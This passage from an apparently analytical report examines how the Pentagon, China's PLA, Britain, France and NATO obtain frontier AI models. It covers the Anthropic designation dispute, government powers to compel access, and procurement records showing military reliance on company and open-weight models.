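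Some people who have worked with the Pentagon describe a less orderly move. La Nación's *Es oficial* ("It's official"), which relays BBC reporting, says staff were still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran a week before the announcement. The BBC's sources said Claude was still part of Maven, whereas Michael had said all the Maven work moved months earlier. Both accounts could be accurate if the main system had switched but some users had not. The sources were mostly anonymous, and Michael was defending his own programme, so it is hard to know which to trust.

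Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, thought the delay showed that such tools can't easily be added and removed. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* ("The Pentagon's problems with AI") reports her view that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. The software around a model, the instructions staff have written for it and the tests it has passed all depend partly on how that model behaves. A civilian company replacing a model would face much of the same work, although most would not need security clearances or have to do it during a war.

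The Pentagon used Claude for seven months after calling it an unacceptable risk. This is weak evidence that officials did not believe their own warning, because suddenly removing a tool during a war would also have been dangerous. Their interest in Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model, is harder to reconcile with the warning. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a month after the designation, and briefed senior officials before offering it to outside partners. Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it around then. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute.

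The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work on sensitive projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Finding software flaws may have been valuable enough to outweigh the concern. The former officials similarly cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos in their brief as a sign of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do.

In the spring of 2026, part of the defence establishment apparently had a model that the public could not buy, because Anthropic chose to offer it. By November, the Pentagon's official position had left its staff without Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-rated public models, which any civilian could buy. A dispute over terms had moved the department from leading civilians to lagging them in access to Anthropic's models.

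### The limits OpenAI describes

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it published principles for its national security work, summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company says its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

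Two of these limits look much like Anthropic's exceptions, and the third goes further. Yet Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language and told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto. The limits may restate what the law and Pentagon policy already require, or the Pentagon may keep the right to interpret them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater", but he runs a competitor and wrote the memo during the dispute.

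The full wording would help settle this, particularly any clause about who decides whether a use breaks the limits. A ban on "directing" autonomous weapons could still allow a model to suggest targets that a person then approves. In its principles, OpenAI describes the role of companies as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", which sounds closer to advice than to a veto. OpenAI's cloud-only delivery may limit the military more than the contract does.

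Customers reacted too. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, and that some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. Losing the Pentagon contract could by itself do Anthropic little financial harm, since its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May.

Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much bigger financial threat. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. The Pentagon had no legal power to impose the ban, and Lin's temporary order in March blocked it before most of that damage could happen.

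### Whether government power can buy early access

A government could put its military ahead in AI if it had the power to make companies hand over their best models early or withhold them from everyone else. It would not have to invent anything or take over the laboratories, the way the US Army took over the atomic bomb project. The US government used or threatened to use several such powers in 2026.

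The US government tried export controls in June, when the Commerce Department imposed an 18-day ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The episode shows that Washington can take a frontier model off the market within days. But it gave the military no evident advantage, because Anthropic switched the models off for everybody. That might have been different if the Pentagon had already installed a copy on a network that Anthropic could not reach, because it would then have been one of the few organisations still able to use the model.

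Testing before release is a gentler route to military access. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for government and industry to evaluate frontier models together. According to Broadband Breakfast, the NSA runs the testing, so its testers could see a model's abilities, perhaps including the most dangerous ones, before the public does. OpenAI supports federal testing but has suggested that the Commerce Department's AI standards centre could do it. The choice of tester affects military access because a civilian tester would not automatically share a model with the armed forces.

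NSA testers would be only a small group with temporary access. If they received a model 30 days before its release and the Pentagon began installing it that day, ordinary staff would probably still get it after the public. The fastest GenAI.mil update with known dates took eight weeks, which would put them almost four weeks behind. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company can leave it.

The Defense Production Act is the most forceful of these powers. Passed in 1950, it lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use it, so the courts never considered whether the act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. Regulations under the act allow a company to reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those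 terms. It is less clear that the act allows the government to force a company to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks.

Compelling a supplier would probably work better for existing models than for future ones. A company under orders could deliver a finished model and leave the Pentagon to run it, but to stay ahead, the Pentagon would also need each new version and engineers willing to adapt it to classified work. Designating Anthropic secured neither, because the designation power can only remove a supplier. The government came closest to a real lead in access with Mythos, which Anthropic offered voluntarily.

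## Procurement records from China, Britain, France and NATO

China's government has far more power over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones, while Britain and most other NATO members have no frontier company to pressure. These buyers' purchase records help test whether the American pattern, in which companies invent the models and armed forces buy them later, depends on how the United States runs its economy. The records are better evidence of invention and access than of fielding, because they seldom show whether soldiers used what their ministries bought.

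### Military-civil fusion

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), long bought most of their equipment from a few state-owned arms groups. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged those groups to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy. Under fusion, civilian firms and universities can compete for contracts that the state groups used to dominate. Subsidies and tax incentives also encourage technology firms to adapt their products for the PLA, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

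A firm that takes part remains a separate business, usually with civilian customers. The PLA still has to find, choose and pay it, and some of that process leaves public records.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The largest public study of these records comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou searched contract award notices published from January 2023 to December 2024 for a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They classified each notice twice, once with a further set of keywords and once with an OpenAI model that applied a written definition, and a person decided when the two results disagreed.

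This produced 2,857 notices. The definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to include drones, virtual-reality training and data processing, so the count is a poor measure of frontier AI work. Prices appear in 2,090 of the notices and add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The average Pentagon AI contract in Fortune's count for roughly the same two years was worth about $2 million. The two counts use different definitions and leave out classified work, so comparing them doesn't show who spends more. In 2021 CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI roughly equal to the US military's, but from a much smaller sample. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains 343 notices from April to November 2020.

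McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The table gives their results, except for the number of contracts won by state-owned groups, which is an estimate based on the average price and the share of notices that gave no price.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
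| State-owned groups | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Firms that report no state ownership won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. State groups received more than 60% of the money, and the biggest winner among them, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and seven universities with close military ties won 114 in total. Universities better known for civilian research also won contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test drones.

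Only one of the 243 apparently private firms, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more contracts, and its independence is doubtful. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when a group that included iFlytek executives took it over. McFaul and colleagues relied on what firms say about their own ownership, so some of these firms probably have undisclosed state ties.

Sichuan Tengden is a better example of what fusion can do. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested in it. It sold the PLA a combat drone, the TB-001, which has since flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state groups supplying a complete weapon system. But the expertise came from a state institute, so the sale is weak evidence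 that civilian inventors are replacing military ones.

The sample contains no classified contracts and lacks some notices from early 2023. The study also did not sort by type the more than 1,200 organisations that won a single contract each, although they account for over 40% of all the notices. The notices name at most the three best bidders, so lower-ranked bids can't be counted. This weakens the apparent evidence of fair competition, which is that state groups, private firms and research institutions each won slightly over 60% of the contracts for which they appear as bidders.

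The largest bias in the public notices probably favours private firms. The PLA advertises openly when it wants bids from companies it does not know, but it can invite trusted suppliers privately. A successful public contract can also lead to unadvertised ones. The notices may therefore overstate how much of the PLA's AI comes from newcomers.

### What the PLA asks for

A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest, make deepfakes, find submarines, or spot the first signs of an epidemic in online data. None was for a major weapon. Many had small budgets and deadlines of only three to six months.

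The PLA seems particularly interested in software that helps officers make decisions, because its leaders don't fully trust their officers' judgement. If so, a perceived weakness could speed up adoption, much as Horowitz suggested fear might.

The other study covered about three requests for every award notice. This ratio doesn't show how many projects failed, because one purchase can generate several documents and the PLA may not publish every result. Probasco and colleagues say the requests cannot show whether any product worked or whether a unit adopted it. Other researchers would have trouble checking the study's reading of the documents, because they have disappeared from the internet and the study withholds references to individual ones as sensitive.

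### Chinese military AI built on company models

For language models, the PLA depends on companies much as the Pentagon does. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. These are a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's platform, which carries around 25,000 a day, but most of the others presumably have nothing to do with AI. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that called for DeepSeek-based tools and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

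Later records name more suppliers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing documents that two US House committees had collected. In October 2024 the PLA sought models from Zhipu for an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where staff practise attacking and defending computers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province with the same requirements in nearly the same words. The two notices could be for separate purchases or for two stages of one.

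DeepSeek, Qwen and some of Zhipu's models are open-weight, so the PLA's engineers can train them further on military documents without the companies knowing. Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, did this with an early version of Meta's Llama. They used it to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, according to *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA. IDSA argues that armed forces have little choice but to adapt existing models, because a frontier model costs too much to make and would be out of date by the time it was ready.

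Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models for distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training a smaller one on its answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber unit wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. The paper appeared in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old.

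Some distillation does not involve American companies. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which could then analyse video after losing its radio link. Such engineering may provide much of what soldiers need. But a team that trains a model on another model's answers, or adapts a downloaded model, is starting from somebody else's invention.

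The public evidence therefore suggests that Chinese companies, and in some cases American ones, are ahead of the PLA in inventing general-purpose AI. A secret Chinese military model could exist, for the same reasons a secret American one could. But it would be odd for the PLA to keep issuing tenders for DeepSeek on its command and cyber systems if it had something much better.

China's companies also seem to have come close to the frontier in at least one field with military uses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, cites an American developer that reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also had "moderate confidence" that a PLA cyber-intelligence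 unit had a channel to Zhipu, based on visits to the company's headquarters, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The unit would not need a channel to get an open-weight model, though it might want one for engineering help or an early look at the next version.

### Whether fusion makes the PLA faster

Dotterrer's argument that China moves quickly, published by the Modern War Institute, draws on Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Vaughn describes a path from a commercial technique to a first military purchase, then to larger follow-on contracts and experiments with how to fight. The short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found fit the first step, from technique to purchase.

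DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February the Chinese state arms group Norinco unveiled a military support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek, and in March FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, relayed the PLA's statement that its hospitals were using the company's models to suggest treatment plans. That gap of about two months is similar to the Pentagon's fastest dated update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and much shorter than its 14 months with OpenAI. But a few hospitals are easier to equip than the Pentagon's three million staff, and neither Norinco nor the PLA has published how well the systems work.

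There are also good reasons to expect delay. Many of the PLA's requests exclude firms that have operated for less than three years, although the rule has exceptions, since DeepSeek dates only from 2023. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, by contrast, seeks out start-ups. Chinese state groups still face little competition for major weapons, and they have historically struggled with the kind of technology the PLA now wants. Private suppliers can also be unreliable. In February 2026 the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust, which had won some of its largest DeepSeek contracts, from military procurement for a year because it had falsified its bidding documents.

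Secrecy probably slows the PLA for the same reason it slows the Pentagon. The cyber unit that could not send classified material to an outside model had to spend time training its own. Hardware is also a constraint. NDTV reports that military-linked universities filed 35 patent applications mentioning Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States stopped exporting to China in 2022, and 15 mentioning Huawei's substitute. A colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters that the American restrictions had affected its work "to some degree".

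Neither side of this argument has data on fielding. The closest evidence is a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, which, like the American claims of enormous time savings, comes without an error rate. Reuters also could not establish whether anyone had supplied the mine-clearing robot dogs that the PLA requested in November 2024.

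On this evidence, military-civil fusion has got thousands of organisations to bid for small contracts, and it may well give the PLA prototypes sooner than the Pentagon gets them. Early prototypes don't always lead to wide use. The US Army received its first IVAS headsets quickly but never fielded them widely. It is unknown whether more of the PLA's prototypes reach ordinary units.

### What Britain, France and NATO have bought

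The European purchases are fewer and larger, and in most of them the supplier is American.

| Buyer | Purchase | Date | Published value | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Maven Smart System, from Palantir | March 2025 | None | Six months from stating the need to buying, with first use planned within another 30 days |
| Britain | Secure cloud, from Google | September 2025 | £400 million | Not published |
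| Britain | Data and AI software, from Palantir | December 2025 | £240.6 million over three years | About three months after the two sides announced a partnership |
| France | Models and services, from Mistral | December 2025 | None | About nine months after a first cooperation agreement |

NATO called its purchase of Palantir's Maven system one of the quickest in its history. It could move fast because Palantir had already spent years developing Maven with the US military. NATO bought the system for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. The purchase does not equip the national armies under that headquarters, and Poland has bought Maven separately.

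Britain's agreement with Palantir followed a partnership that the government announced during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the Ministry of Defence said they would look together for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. The ministry awarded the December contract without competition, and it was about three times the size of Palantir's previous main contract there, from 2022. Ministry staff were already using Palantir's software, so the three months between the partnership and the contract are a poor guide to how long a new supplier would wait.

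Britain is also building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its forces. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for it and aimed to deliver it by 2027, ten years after the Pentagon started Project Maven.

In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric on AI and its practice, with staff still often treating AI as a novelty. The committee thought Britain had the potential for a strong defence AI industry but that the existing one was underdeveloped. It blamed weak digital infrastructure, poorly managed data, a shortage of skilled staff and a procurement system that was hard for smaller firms to enter. A House of Lords committee had reached a similar view of procurement in December 2023. These findings match what Bowne and others said about the Pentagon before GenAI.mil, which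 suggests that slow adoption is not unique to the United States. The findings predate the contracts in the table, but buying from Google and Palantir does little by itself to fix data or skills.

France has tried to keep more of the work at home. In 2024 it set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year, to develop AI for the armed forces and oversee its use. AMIAD manages an agreement with Mistral, the French company whose models are the closest to the frontier of any in Europe. The agreement covers all the armed forces and several public research bodies, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls.

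An earlier French project shows how seeking independence can slow procurement. In 2017 the defence ministry began work on Artemis.IA, a data-analysis platform meant to spare the armed forces from relying on Palantir. It took until 2022 to award the contract for full deployment to a joint venture of two French companies. NATO acquired Maven in six months, but its foreign maker can raise the price or change the terms.

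### Behind their suppliers, and dependent on foreign ones

European armed forces, like the Pentagon, wait for models that civilians already use to be approved and installed, but they also depend on companies that answer to another country's government. Britain cannot threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and the 18-day US ban on foreign users in June 2026 applied to British citizens too. A similar order during a war could last longer and might cover models that an ally was using for intelligence work.

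American policy could unintentionally widen the second gap. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside the frontier laboratories and, when they spot an important advance, negotiate a period of exclusive military use before the public release. The government would compensate the company for lost sales. The aim is to stay ahead of China, whose companies can begin distilling a model as soon as it is on sale. But unless the plan made exceptions for allies, their armed forces would have to wait as well.

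Open-weight models narrow both gaps because a ministry can install one without the maker's help and keep using it whatever a foreign government decides. Dotterrer reports that the best of them are only three months behind the frontier. If that is right, the ministry's own delays will usually matter more than the difference between models.

However, a country that downloads a model can keep using it but still depends on the developer for the next version. Countries with no frontier laboratory often build on Chinese models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives two civilian examples: Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model, and Singapore's flagship model is built on Qwen. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese developers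 now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so France's choice avoids that problem. France still depends on foreign hardware. The defence ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with the French operator Orange, to build AMIAD's classified supercomputer. A ministry also needs engineers who can adapt an open-weight model and keep it running, and the British committee found such engineers in short supply.

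A NATO army would probably hesitate to put a Chinese model on a secret network, even one with no outside connection. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also conclude that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance. An army that rules out Chinese models therefore has to choose among weaker ones, and will likely lag the frontier by more than three months.
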